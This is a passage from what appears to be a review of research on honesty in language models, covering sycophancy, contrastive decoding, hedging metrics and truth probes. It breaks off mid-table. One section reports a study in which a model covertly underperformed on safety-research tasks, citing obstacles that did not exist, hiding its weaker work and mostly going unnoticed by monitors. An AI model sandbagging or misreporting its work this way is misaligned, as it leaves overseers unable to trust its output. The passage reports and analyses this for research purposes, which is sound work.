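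Joswin and colleagues argue that the physician's hint erases the model's knowledge. They trained probes on neutral runs to read the letter of the correct answer. On questions where the hint changed Gemma's answer, the probes' accuracy fell from above 90% to about 5% after the override layer, well below the 25% expected from guessing. But when the model answers correctly in a neutral run, the correct letter is also the letter it is about to output, so the probes may have learned to read the model's upcoming answer instead. Chen and colleagues found attention heads in late layers that encode whichever answer the model goes on to give.

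The hint also can't have completely erased the model's knowledge in this experiment. It came after the question and the options, so it could not change the hidden states at those positions, and whatever they contained was still available. Sometimes the knowledge even appeared in the model's written reasoning. Gemma reasoned correctly that a patient with untreated diabetes would have low bicarbonate, then chose the physician's option, which listed it as high.

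### Evidence that the model registers the error

Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, looked for a signal of falsehood that persists under social pressure. Pandey ranked the attention heads of twelve open models twice, first by how much their output differed between users with right and wrong opinions, then by how much it differed between isolated true and false statements. A median of 67% of the top heads appeared in both rankings. Switching off the 13 shared heads in Gemma-2-2B raised its agreement with mistaken users from 28% to 81%, while its accuracy on isolated statements stayed at about 70%.

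The shared heads therefore help the model disagree. But the increase comes from prompts on which the model would normally have resisted, so it is weaker evidence about the 28% on which the model already agreed. A decoding rule meant to make the model more honest would have to act on that 28%.

Pandey also tracked the answers through the layers of three models, measuring the difference in margin between prompts on which the model resisted the user and prompts on which it agreed.

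| Model | Number of layers | Largest difference | Layer of the largest difference | Difference at the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 26 | 20.1 | 19 | 8.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 32 | 6.6 | 30 | 3.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 80 | 1.9 | 80 | 1.9 |

Pandey interprets the earlier peaks in the two smaller models as signs of a correct answer that later layers override, and suggests that larger models spread this process over many layers. The measure doesn't establish this, because it compares two groups of prompts. The difference between them could peak where the agreeing prompts leaned most strongly towards agreement, even if the correct answer was never ahead on any of those prompts. The effect of scale is also uncertain because the comparison includes only one large model.

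Feng and colleagues used the tuned lens, a version of the logit lens that adds a trained correction for each layer to make early readings more reliable. Without a suggestion, neither answer had a clear lead in the early and middle layers of Qwen2.5-7B. This fits the account of Chen and colleagues better than the idea that the model settles on an answer and later discards it.

When researchers tell a model to lie, they can be more confident about what it believes, because they can choose facts it almost always gets right. In *Can LLMs Lie?*, Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) asked Llama-3.1-8B to lie about the capital of Australia. The logit lens showed "Sydney" and "Melbourne" in the middle and late layers at the formatting tokens before the reply, so the model was already preparing false answers. They also tested it on questions that it normally answered truthfully and lied about almost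 perfectly on request. Switching off 12 of its 1,024 attention heads reduced its false answers to the rate when it was not asked to lie. Switching off heads changes the model's computation, which a decoding rule cannot do.

### What DoLa would do with a flattering answer

None of these studies tested DoLa, but we can predict its choice from its formula. Suppose the correct answer's probability falls from 0.6 at the early layer to 0.3 at the final layer, while the flattering answer's rises from 0.2 to 0.6. DoLa scores each answer by the logarithm of the ratio of its final probability to its early one. The correct answer scores log 0.5, or −0.69, and the flattering answer scores log 3, or 1.10. Both pass the plausibility constraint, so DoLa picks the flattering answer.

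It also makes that answer more dominant. For a flattering answer $F$ and a right answer $R$, the odds under DoLa are the final layer's odds divided by the early layer's:

$$\frac{P_{\text{DoLa}}(F)}{P_{\text{DoLa}}(R)} = \frac{q_N(F)/q_N(R)}{q_M(F)/q_M(R)}$$

In this example, ordinary decoding favours the flattering answer by 2 to 1, and DoLa favours it by 6 to 1. DoLa therefore penalises the correct answer for being more probable in the early layers.

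The result depends on the early layer that DoLa selects. These invented cases all end with 0.3 for the right answer and 0.6 for the flattering one:

| Early layer | Right answer, early | Flattering answer, early | Odds of flattery under DoLa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favours the right answer | 0.6 | 0.2 | 6 to 1 |
| Undecided | 0.25 | 0.25 | 2 to 1, as without DoLa |
| Favours flattery more than the final layer does | 0.1 | 0.7 | 1 to 3.5 |

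The undecided case resembles what Chen and colleagues found in Llama-3.1-8B. If DoLa chose layer 16 or earlier, it would probably leave the sycophantic answer in place. It would help only if the late layers had partly corrected an earlier preference for that answer. *Wrong Before Right* (2026) documents late corrections of this kind in prompts where the right answer depends on a negation or a similar change of meaning. When the late layers finish the correction, though, ordinary decoding already gives the right answer.

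The claim that DoLa can amplify sycophancy is an inference from its formula until someone reports a direct test. A simple one would run DoLa on questions that a model answers correctly until a user disagrees, and record both the layer DoLa chooses and the model's answer.

### Answering from a middle layer

Early exit uses a middle layer's prediction as the answer, while DoLa subtracts that prediction from the final layer's. When the two layers favour different answers, early exit picks the middle layer's choice and DoLa moves further towards the final layer's. If early exit makes a model more accurate on such questions, DoLa with the same layer should make it less accurate.

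Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, tested early exit, which takes a model's prediction from an intermediate layer, on models that had seen misleading examples. The prompt contained up to 40 labelled texts, such as film reviews marked positive or negative. When every label was wrong, GPT-J classified new texts correctly 37.4% of the time, averaged over 14 datasets, while its prediction after layer 16 was correct 47.7% of the time. When the labels were correct, stopping at layer 16 lowered accuracy only slightly, from 65.5% to 64.0%. The scoring compared each label's probability with its usual level, so a general preference for one label can't explain the gain.

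The benefit was much smaller in GPT2-XL (2.7 points) and GPT-NeoX (0.9 points), and the GPT-NeoX gain could be sampling error. Even in GPT-J, early exit recovered only about a third of the accuracy lost to the false examples. It is also debatable whether the model was being dishonest, because the examples swapped the labels consistently and a model that copied the swap was arguably following the prompt.

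Stopping at an early layer looks less promising for sycophancy. In Llama-3.1-8B, stopping at layer 16 would yield a near-random choice among the four options, because no answer has emerged by then. By the time an answer emerges, the user's opinion has already influenced it.

Early exit can also discard useful processing in the late layers. *MLLMs Get It Right, Then Get It Wrong* (2026) examines vision-language models whose text input contradicts the picture. Late layers pulled some correct answers towards the false text. But when the model answered correctly despite the conflict, the late layers shifted its prediction towards the picture or kept it steady in 89% of cases. The proposed method therefore returns to an earlier prediction only when it detects a shift away from the picture, so its value depends on how well it recognizes harmful shifts.

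### Subtracting the influence of the user

A contrastive rule can target sycophancy more directly if its amateur is more sycophantic than its expert. *A Systematic Study of Training-Free Methods for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) describes several rules whose amateur is the same model with a prompt that brings out unwanted behaviour. *Sycophancy in Vision-Language Models* (2024) applies the idea to leading questions. The method rewrites the question in neutral form, runs the model on both versions, and applies the same formula as the other contrastive rules for images, with the neutral version as the expert and the leading version as the amateur. At a contrast strength $\alpha$ of zero, this is ordinary decoding on the neutral question, which already removes the user's influence. At higher strengths, the subtraction also penalizes whatever the user suggested, even if it was true.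 Suppose the model gives the right answer a probability of 60% and a wrong one 40% when asked neutrally, and 90% and 10% when the user suggests the right answer. With $\alpha$ at 1, the odds of the right answer are the neutral odds squared divided by the leading odds, $1.5^2/9$, or 1 to 4. The model would contradict both a correct user and its own neutral answer. A fair test of such a rule has to include users who are right and compare the rule with just asking the neutral question.

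Activation steering has the same problem. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) found that a steering direction meant to suppress sycophancy captured agreement in general. Steering with it reduced agreement with correct statements of well-established facts by 30% when the prompt was neutral, but by only 3% when it was casual. A more selective intervention may be possible. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) found that sycophantic and genuine agreement were barely distinguishable in layers 5 to 20 of Llama-3.3-70B but almost perfectly separable in layers 65 to 80. The late hidden states contain the distinction that a good decoding rule would need, but subtracting an early layer's prediction doesn't isolate it.

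### Dishonesty spread over a whole task

In all of these experiments, researchers can identify the token where an honest answer and a dishonest one diverge. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (OpenAI, November 2026) describes a case without such a token. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model completed about 10% of the graded items in coding tasks presented as safety research, compared with 16% in matched tasks presented as capabilities research, and it did not disclose that its work was worse. Employees had seen it give up on solutions that worked and cite obstacles that did not exist. The weaker work was associated with the model's ethical doubts, and OpenAI's monitors missed most of it. A decoding rule compares possible next tokens, but a decision to abandon a good approach can unfold over thousands of tokens, each a plausible continuation of the text before it. Making each factual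 answer match the model's beliefs would not make the model disclose that it was holding back. OpenAI says an open refusal would arguably have been appropriate for many of these tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitors.

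## Measurements of hedging against a model's own confidence

A decoding rule can change how firmly a model states an answer without changing the answer itself. This makes the model more honest if its wording is firmer where its confidence is higher. Since 2024, researchers have scored how well wording matches confidence for each claim. These scores can be misleading, because a model that hedges every claim equally can score higher than most models do.

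### Estimating confidence from repeated answers

In 2024, Yona and colleagues proposed measuring a model's confidence in a claim as the share of its answers to a repeated question that don't contradict the claim. They look for contradictions rather than differences in meaning because models often add detail. "Hawaii" and "Honolulu, Hawaii" differ in meaning, but alternating between them doesn't indicate uncertainty about where Barack Obama was born. A second model judges which answers contradict each other. Confidence scores based on its judgments had a correlation of 0.97 with scores based on the researchers' own labels for 100 examples.

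Semantic entropy, a related measure, groups the sampled answers by meaning and measures how widely they spread across the groups. Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025) use it in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, but point out that it is also low when a model replies "I don't know" every time, as if the model were sure of something.

Both measures depend on how the researchers draw the extra answers. *Semantic uncertainty in advanced decoding methods for LLM generation* (2025) reports an average semantic entropy on reading questions of 0.41 under a baseline rule and 1.53 under a rule that explores several lines of reasoning. In *MetaFaith*, Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025) collected their extra answers with beam search, which favours the highest-scoring texts instead of drawing answers in proportion to their probability, so an unlikely answer may count as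 much as a likely one. A comparison of decoding rules therefore has to draw the extra answers in the same way for every rule.

Repeated answers also can't reveal a belief that the model never expresses. The small model that answered YES to all 1,200 logic questions would repeat YES on nearly every resample, so its unhedged YES would look faithful, even though its margins ranked the conclusions well. A model that always gives in to a user's wrong opinion would look just as faithful. Confidence estimated this way measures how consistent the model's output is, and it is evidence of belief only where the output isn't already distorted.

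### Rating how certain an answer sounds

The other half of the comparison is decisiveness, the probability a reader would give to a claim from the wording alone. Researchers ask a judge model to estimate this probability and check its estimates against human ratings. Yona and colleagues added hedges to 100 answers and found that their judge generally agreed with a survey of what people take such phrases to mean. Liu and colleagues repeated the check on 300 answers and found that the earlier set-up had a correlation of only 0.21 with the human ratings, compared with 0.67 for their own judge. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports 0.88 for short answers with a newer judge. The judges' ratings have therefore improved, but small differences between scores from different studies mean little.

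Readers disagree about how much confidence a hedge expresses, and a better judge can't remove that disagreement. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) reviews studies in which people used "possible" for probabilities from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. People also take "possible" to mean a higher chance when it refers to deafness than when it refers to insomnia, even if the two are equally common. Speakers also hedge to be polite or to avoid blame, so a model that learned from their writing may have picked up hedges that had little to do with confidence.

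### What uniform hedging scores

The faithfulness score $F$ is 1 minus the average gap between the decisiveness $d$ of each claim and the model's confidence $c$ in it. Suppose a model makes four claims, and its confidence in them is 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3.

| Way of answering | Decisiveness of the four claims | Average gap | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| States everything flatly | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
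| Gives every claim the same hedge | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Hedges the wrong way round | 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Matches each hedge to its claim | 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 | 0 | 1.0 |

The uniform hedge recovers half of what the flat answer lost, but a reader still can't tell which claim is weakest. The reversed hedges score the same as flat statements, but they are worse for the reader, who would trust the weakest claim most.

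Averaging $F$ over a whole dataset creates another problem. A model that never hedges has an average equal to its mean confidence, so it looks faithful on easy questions and unfaithful on hard ones. Yona and colleagues therefore introduced conditional mean faithful generation, or cMFG. It sorts the answers by confidence into ten bins, averages $F$ within each bin, and then averages the bins with equal weight. In effect, it estimates the score the model would get if its confidence were spread evenly from 0 to 1:

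$$\text{cMFG} = \int_0^1 \mathbb{E}\left[F \mid c = v\right] dv$$

With an even spread, the score of a model that always speaks with the same decisiveness $k$ follows directly:

$$1 - \int_0^1 |k - c|\, dc = 1 - \frac{k^2 + (1-k)^2}{2} = \frac{1}{2} + k(1-k)$$

A model that states everything flatly ($k = 1$) scores 0.5. A model that hedges everything equally scores 0.75 at $k = 0.5$ and still scores 0.71 at $k = 0.7$.

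This conflicts with how the papers describe the scale. Yona and colleagues give 0.5 as the score both for always answering decisively and for answering with random decisiveness. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) assigns 0.5 to any random or constant level of expressed confidence. When decisiveness is unrelated to confidence, the formula gives ½ plus the average of $k(1-k)$, where $k$ is the decisiveness of each answer. This equals 0.5 only if every answer has a decisiveness of exactly 0 or 1, even if the choice between them is random. For decisiveness drawn evenly between 0 and 1, the score is about 0.67. Hedges unrelated to confidence can therefore score anything from 0.5 to 0.75, and only a score above 0.75 rules them out by itself.

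The bottom of the scale is misleading too. If a model's confidence is spread evenly, hedging that exactly reverses it ($d = 1 - c$) scores 0.5, although *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, the fine-tuning study from October 2025, describes 0 as the score of a model whose hedges run opposite to its confidence. If all ten bins contain answers, no hedging can score below 0.2. Liu and colleagues report several lower scores, including 0.00 for GPT-4o-Mini on one dataset, so some bins must have been empty in those tests. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* uses a variant, cMFG\*, that averages only over the range of confidence a model uses. This deals with empty bins but gives uniform hedging more credit. For example, if a model's confidence runs from 0.6 to 1, a constant decisiveness of 0.8 scores 0.9.

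### Scores from 2024 to 2026

The first results, now mainly of historical interest, come from Yona and colleagues, who in 2024 tested five models from the Gemini and GPT families on PopQA, whose questions are often about obscure people and works, and on questions from search engine users. With an ordinary prompt and greedy decoding, all the scores were between 0.52 and 0.57. A score near 0.5 does indicate failure here, because the models never hedged, however uncertain they were. Asking them to hedge when uncertain raised Gemini Ultra's score on PopQA to 0.70, but adding worked examples to the request lowered it to 0.53. Even in the best cases, decisiveness was only weakly related to confidence.

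The scores leave out questions that the model declined to answer. The share of these questions rose from about 1% to 10% when the prompt asked for hedging. If a decoding rule made a model decline more often, a report of its score would also need to give the refusal rate, as with TruthfulQA.

*MetaFaith* extended the test to 16 models and 10 datasets. Without a request to hedge, the models' average scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.54. With the best of several simple requests for each dataset, they ranged from 0.50 to 0.62. Liu and colleagues then wrote longer system prompts that describe the model as highly aware of its own certainty and give examples of hedges. They also tried prompts with the examples but no mention of self-awareness. These are the PopQA results with prompts that GPT-4o generated:

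| Model | Simple request | Hedge examples only | Examples and self-awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| GPT-4o-Mini | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.72 |

The examples alone produced between about half and four-fifths of each gain, though Liu and colleagues conclude that the appeal to self-awareness is crucial. No score exceeds what a model could get by hedging every claim to the same degree, so the scores don't show whether the models learned to hedge the right claims or moved from flat statements to moderate hedging everywhere.

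Liu and colleagues also tested temperature, a decoding setting. For each of four models, they chose one temperature that brought confidence closer to accuracy on a separate set of questions. Over four datasets, the faithfulness score rose in 8 of the 16 comparisons, fell in 5 and stayed the same in 3, with changes between −0.04 and +0.09. A fixed temperature does not adapt to which claims are doubtful. It can also change how much the sampled answers vary, and therefore the estimate of confidence.

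In May 2026, Yona and colleagues scored leading models at 0.5 to 0.7 and described the models' hedging as weakly aligned with their confidence. That description may overstate the alignment, because a model whose hedges ignore its confidence could score anywhere in that range.

### Training a model to hedge by its own samples

The fine-tuning study gives stronger evidence that hedges can track confidence. The study sampled ten answers to each question, estimated the confidence in each answer from the other nine, and attached a phrase from a fixed scale. The scale runs from "impossible" for confidence up to 0.1, through "possible" and "likely", to "certain" above 0.9. The study then trained the model on the hedged answers. On PopQA, OLMo2-13B's score rose from 0.52 to 0.78, and the model scored about as well on two datasets it had not trained on.

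The model's score of 0.78 is only just above the constant-hedge limit of 0.75, but its phrases ranged over the whole scale. If we treat each phrase as the midpoint of its range, the same mix of phrases assigned at random would score about 0.63. The gap between 0.63 and 0.78 is good evidence that the hedges depended on the model's confidence.

The decoding rule made little difference to the trained model's score, which was 0.78 with greedy decoding, 0.76 with plain sampling and 0.80 with top-p sampling at 0.7. Training had taught the model to hedge its unlikely answers as well as its likely ones, so when a rule led to a different answer, the hedge usually suited that answer too.

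On obscure questions, the scale can turn a best guess into a denial. About 54% of the trained model's PopQA answers described their own claim as "impossible" or "almost impossible". One answer said it was unlikely that Bryan Elsley directed *Two of Us*. This wording may match the model's confidence, but "my best guess is Bryan Elsley, though I doubt it" would be more useful to the reader. The accuracy check didn't detect this problem because it counted an answer as correct if the right name appeared anywhere in it, even if the answer called that name impossible.

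### Whether a hedge has a stable meaning

A model might use "perhaps" differently from people but consistently, so that a user could learn how much confidence the word indicates. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this with 13 models and 11 datasets. For each hedge, they averaged the model's confidence over all the sentences that contained it. If that average is 0.7 for "perhaps", then "perhaps" means 0.7 for that model, even if readers interpret it differently.

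This avoids the disputed step of rating decisiveness. It also detects empty hedging that cMFG can miss, since hedges used without regard to the model's confidence would all have about the same average confidence.

On new questions from the same dataset, a hedge's average differed from the model's confidence in individual sentences by 0.08 to 0.16, depending on the model. On other datasets, the difference was 0.12 to 0.29. The averages for different hedges were close together, although the models' confidence usually ranged from 0 to 1.

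The order of the hedges looked more stable across datasets, partly because Liu and Cohan counted the absence of a hedge as one of the markers. Without it, the average correlation between rankings from different datasets fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini-2.5-Flash, though it didn't change for Qwen3-1.7B. Most of the models seem to separate plain statements from hedged ones better than they separate one hedge from another. A decoding rule that made "probably" more likely would add a word that doesn't have a fixed meaning even for the model.

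### A direction for sounding uncertain

Experiments on hidden states help explain how a model's wording can differ from its confidence. Ji and colleagues collected questions a model answered with heavy hedging and questions it answered firmly. They averaged the hidden states at the last token of the questions in each group, then subtracted the firm group's average from the hedged group's. The difference is a direction in the hidden states for how uncertain the model will sound. Directions from three datasets were similar in the middle and late layers. Adding the direction to the hidden states made answers more hedged, and subtracting it made them firmer.

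How uncertain a model sounded was a poor predictor of its semantic entropy. For Llama-3.1-8B, the correlation between the two was 0.59 on trivia questions, 0.38 on search questions and 0.05 on PopQA. Steering the model by a fixed amount along the hedging direction changes its wording whether or not it is sure, so the effect is much like changing the threshold at which it hedges.

Ji and colleagues then varied the strength of the push by question, setting it to the measured uncertainty minus the uncertainty in the wording, with a minimum of zero. They applied it to answers that a detector had flagged as likely errors. The table shows averages over the three datasets as percentages of all questions. The researchers counted all wrong answers from before the change as confident.

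| Model | Confident errors | Hedged errors after | Refusals | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.4 → 22.3 | 3.4 | 19.1 → 27.9 | 48.5 → 46.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 46.9 → 29.1 | 6.3 | 7.8 → 21.2 | 45.3 → 43.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.1 → 34.6 | 8.5 | 16.2 → 22.1 | 35.7 → 34.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 29.7 → 23.5 | 3.5 | 6.1 → 10.1 | 64.1 → 62.9 |

About two-thirds of the fall in confident errors on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral came from refusals, although Ji and colleagues present the method as an alternative to abstention. However, expressed uncertainty on Llama-3.1-8B rose more for wrong answers (from 0.49 to 0.61) than for correct ones (from 0.17 to 0.20), and its correlation with semantic entropy rose from 0.34 to 0.55.

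Part of the effect didn't depend on the direction of the push. Pushing Llama-3.1-8B's hidden states by the same amount in a random direction cut confident errors on the trivia questions from 23.3% to 20.1%, while the real direction cut them to 19.0%. On the other two datasets, the random push achieved less than half the reduction that the real direction did.

*Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi, 2026) looked for the mechanism behind overconfidence in Qwen3-4B, using short stories in which the evidence either settles a question or leaves it open. For example, if a pencil is in the red, white or blue box and isn't in the white one, the right answer is that it "might" be in the blue one. The model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of the open cases when it answered in words, and in 80% when it gave a confidence score from 1 to 5.

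Mazzaccara and colleagues broke the model's middle layers down into features, which are patterns of activity that a separate trained network picks out. Certainty was the default, and a small group of features overrode it to produce "might". No separate set of features drove the certain answers. Suppressing 20 of the uncertainty features on open cases that the model had answered correctly cut its expression of uncertainty from 99% to 0%. Suppressing the top 20 certainty features in the settled cases changed nothing. When the researchers boosted the uncertainty features in the 34 open cases where the model had sounded certain, 32 answers became suitably uncertain.

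The same boost turned 30 of 82 unwarranted answers into "I don't know", but it corrected only 1 of 241 overconfident numeric scores. So a model can start saying "might" and still rate its confidence 5 out of 5. The features may affect more than wording, though, since they also affect whether the model answers. Suppressing them could remove part of the model's assessment that the question is open, and the experiment didn't check whether that assessment remained elsewhere. The experiment also tested only one small model, without extended reasoning.

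### Rules that hedge according to measured uncertainty

Both experiments change hidden states, but a decoding rule can separate tone from confidence more directly. A constant bonus for "probably" may well raise a model's cMFG, although the extra hedges don't depend on the model's confidence. If the rule instead sets the bonus from the disagreement among 20 sampled answers, the reader can learn from the added hedges how much the model's answers vary. Adding these hedges is honest if the rule measures confidence under ordinary sampling and makes the hedge stronger as confidence falls.

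The procedure behind the fine-tuning study works this way without any training. The researchers trained a model to imitate it because running it for every question takes a lot of compute. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) describes another version, which rewrites a finished answer to match a confidence signal such as token probabilities or semantic uncertainty.

A probe could replace the repeated samples, with some loss of accuracy. When Ji and colleagues estimated both kinds of uncertainty from the hidden state at the end of the question, confident errors on PopQA fell from 33.7% to 29.7%. When they measured uncertainty from the answers, confident errors fell further, to 21.6%.

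*Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap* (Yona, Aharoni and Geva, 2024) proposes a decoding rule that needs no hedges. Decoding with Response Aggregation, or DRAG, samples several answers and returns the most informative answer that is consistent with them. If eight samples for the Neptune question give 1845 and two give 1846, DRAG could return "the 1840s". That answer is true, and the model's confidence in it is nearly full, so stating it without a hedge is faithful. With a single sample, DRAG is the same as ordinary decoding. Self-consistency, an older method, returns the most common answer instead, so it would give "1845" with no sign of doubt.

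Unlike a uniform hedge, DRAG makes the content of the answer depend on the model's uncertainty. Telling a model to do this is much less effective. When Yona and colleagues asked models in 2024 to give a less specific answer when unsure, the scores stayed between 0.51 and 0.54.

The rule also discards information about how the samples were split. An even split between 1845 and 1846 would produce the same "1840s" as a split of eight to two, so the reader can't see the model's best guess. When the samples have little in common, the consistent answer can be uninformative, as when someone asks which music label represents a singer and the answer is "a music label".

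Decoding rules can also respond to uncertainty without reporting it. *Do Uncertainty Signals Help?* (2026) studies decoding that rewrites a passage when a signal such as the entropy of the next-token probabilities is high. The new passage may be more accurate, but it can sound as certain as any other, and the reader isn't told that the signal was high. Token entropy is also high when a model is choosing between two ways of saying the same thing, so a hedge based on it could express doubt about a fact when only the wording is uncertain.

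Even a hedge that matches the model's confidence leaves out the reason for the doubt. Yona and colleagues (2026) point out that a model may be unsure because the question is ambiguous or because it lacks the knowledge, and the reader needs a different reply in each case. Sampling alone doesn't distinguish the two cases. It also doesn't detect a distorted answer that the model repeats every time. If a user's wrong opinion leads the model to answer 1851 in all ten samples, DRAG will return "1851" with no hedge and no loss of detail.

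## Whether probes measure belief

A probe might detect a distorted answer that repeated sampling misses, but only if it reads what the model believes. The tests of vision models, logic questions and DoLa all relied on a probe to do this. Training a probe on labelled examples guarantees only that it finds some difference between the true and false ones.

### Other differences between true and false sentences

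A probe can separate true statements from false ones without measuring what the model believes. People write "Paris is in France" more often than "Paris is in Japan", more people would accept it, and its words fit together better. A probe that had learned any of these differences would sort the pair correctly. If the training prompts include instructions about when to lie, the probe may learn to detect those instructions instead.

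Researchers who use probes acknowledge that they may measure something other than belief. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) concedes that its truth probes may track coherence or likelihood. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, suspect that probes read the overlap between the facts and widely accepted opinion, because models learn from text that people wrote. *Not One Belief* (2026) warns that a probe can learn the task itself. Opinion and fact coincide on most simple statements, so a probe that tracked either would score well. They differ on misconceptions, which are the subject of TruthfulQA's questions.

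There is some evidence that truth probes don't simply track opinion. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* also trained a probe to separate claims that people of a past era believed from claims that were false for that era. This probe's direction was almost unrelated to the truth probe's. That makes it less plausible that the truth probe tracks what some group of people would accept, although it could still be tracking likelihood.

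Even a representation of truth isn't necessarily a belief. *Are language models rational?* (2024) points out that minds have many representations that aren't beliefs, and that a belief is defective if it is false. A model processing a novel may represent what a character thinks, and that representation isn't defective if the character is mistaken.

### What a belief reading requires

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) proposes four criteria. A probe's readings should be accurate about the facts, coherent (so that a statement and its negation aren't both rated probable), and uniform across subjects, and the model should use the representation being probed. Accuracy and coherence aren't enough to show that a probe measures belief. Many other properties correlate with truth, and a probe of popular opinion would also give opposite readings for most statements and their negations.

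Accuracy is also an awkward test of belief. If a model is 80% confident that Galle found Neptune in 1845, a perfect belief probe should read 1845, but an accuracy test would mark that reading wrong. Researchers can avoid this by testing only questions the model answers correctly. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) defines a model's "default belief" as the answer it gives consistently as an ordinary assistant with no incentive to lie. The researchers sample five responses to each question and discard questions whose answers don't match the facts. They then test whether eight earlier probes recover the default belief when the model plays a character who denies it. This is a fair test of whether a probe still works during role-play, but it can't show that the probe would read a false belief correctly, because the test includes no false beliefs.

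Questioning the model has limits too. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, describes a model that agrees to choose a secret number between 1 and 10 and replies only "DONE". If it later says "7", that doesn't show it had chosen 7. Suppose researchers run the game several times with greedy decoding and switch to sampling only for the final reply. The hidden states are identical until that reply, yet the number can vary, so the runs can't each have chosen a different number beforehand. A neutral question therefore shows what the model favours once asked. For a stable fact this may be all that matters, but it is weak evidence of an earlier plan or choice.

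A belief should also survive reasonable suppositions. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) probes statements of the form "Given x, P", where x is anything the model doesn't disbelieve. The probability a probe gives to P alone predicts only part of how stable that probability is when x is added, so a single reading at the end of a question doesn't fully measure stability. The remaining variation in stability between statements is similar across models.

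### Consistency under negation and other changes of form

Negation is a simple test of coherence because it reverses the truth of a sentence while leaving most of the words unchanged. Bao and colleagues trained probes on plain statements about six topics, such as cities and chemical symbols, and tested them on the negated versions.

| Model | Topics on which the probes did better than chance |
|---|---|
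| Llama-2-7B | 0 of 6 |
| Llama-2-13B | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 6 of 6 |

Levinstein and Herrmann reported the same failure in 2023 and blamed the probes. Bao and colleagues blame the weaker models instead, because the choice between four kinds of probe made little difference in the stronger ones. But they counted any AUC above 0.5 as a success, so even six successes out of six don't mean the readings were reliable.

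Other results support the probes. In Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained on single statements also worked on pairs joined by "and" or "or", on exam and trivia questions, and on questions about a supplied passage. On the exam questions, these probes generally did better than probes trained on the exam questions themselves. Adding worked examples to the prompt generally made the probes' readings more accurate, and sets of examples that included wrong answers helped about as much as fully correct sets.

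A control with random weights shows that the probes don't create the truth signal themselves. On statements about animals, their AUC was between 0.50 and 0.58 for a randomly initialized copy of Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 1.0 for the trained model. The control also counts against crude word patterns as the explanation, because those would have survived in the random copy. But it can't separate belief from a sense of which sentences are plausible, because that sense also comes from training.

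Bao and colleagues also used a probe to filter 20 sampled answers to each trivia question. Before filtering, 55.3% of the answers were correct. The probe accepted 80.3% of all the answers, and 64.1% of those it accepted were correct. So only about 20% of the rejected answers were correct, but the probe also accepted nearly two-thirds of the wrong answers. It may have misread the model's belief in some of these cases and correctly detected a false belief in others, but we can't distinguish the two from these figures.

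### Sensitivity to irrelevant context

*Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) tested how other sentences in the prompt affect a probe's reading. In one example, the question is whether New York has its shortest period of daylight in December or June. The premises say that New York is in the northern hemisphere and that December falls in that hemisphere's winter. The researchers compared the probe's readings for an answer when the prompt included these premises, unrelated premises, premises with randomly replaced letters, or no premises.

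Relevant premises moved the probes' readings in the right direction. For Llama-2-7B, a probe trained without premises gave answers an average probability of 0.50 when the prompt contained no premises. Adding premises raised the average to 0.78 for answers they supported and lowered it to 0.24 for answers they contradicted. But scrambled premises changed individual readings 1.04 times as much as relevant premises did, and unrelated premises changed them 0.90 times as much. For a probe trained with premises, these ratios fell to 0.52 and 0.58, which are still large because scrambled and unrelated premises should have no effect.

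The model's own probabilities for "correct" and "incorrect" were about as unstable, with ratios of 0.96 and 0.90. The instability may therefore come from what the model represents, and a probe that reported it would be accurate. Either way, an irrelevant remark in a prompt could change which answer counts as honest on the agreement measure $H$.

Schouten and colleagues also found signs that models use these directions. In Llama-2-13B, they moved the hidden states of true premises towards "false" along a probe's direction. The probability of answers that the premises supported fell by up to about ten percentage points, and the probability of answers that the premises contradicted rose. They measured these changes with the same probe, so the result shows that the direction influences later probe readings, but not that it influences what the model says.

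### Whether the model uses what the probe reads

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) measured how removing a truth probe's direction affects a model's answers. They told Gemma-2-9B to answer incorrectly when judging whether statements were true or false. The probe still separated true statements from false ones with an AUC of 0.98. When they removed its direction from the hidden state at layer 20, 18.1% of the answers changed. The direction therefore has some causal effect, but most answers didn't depend on it alone.

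They then used a sparse autoencoder, a separately trained network, to break the hidden state into 16,384 features. They ranked the features by how closely each aligned with the probe, and again by how strongly a small change in each would affect the margin between "True" and "False". Only two features were in the top 16 of both rankings. The table shows what happened when they removed different sets of 16 features.

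| Features removed | Answers that changed | Change in the probe's reading |
|---|---|---|
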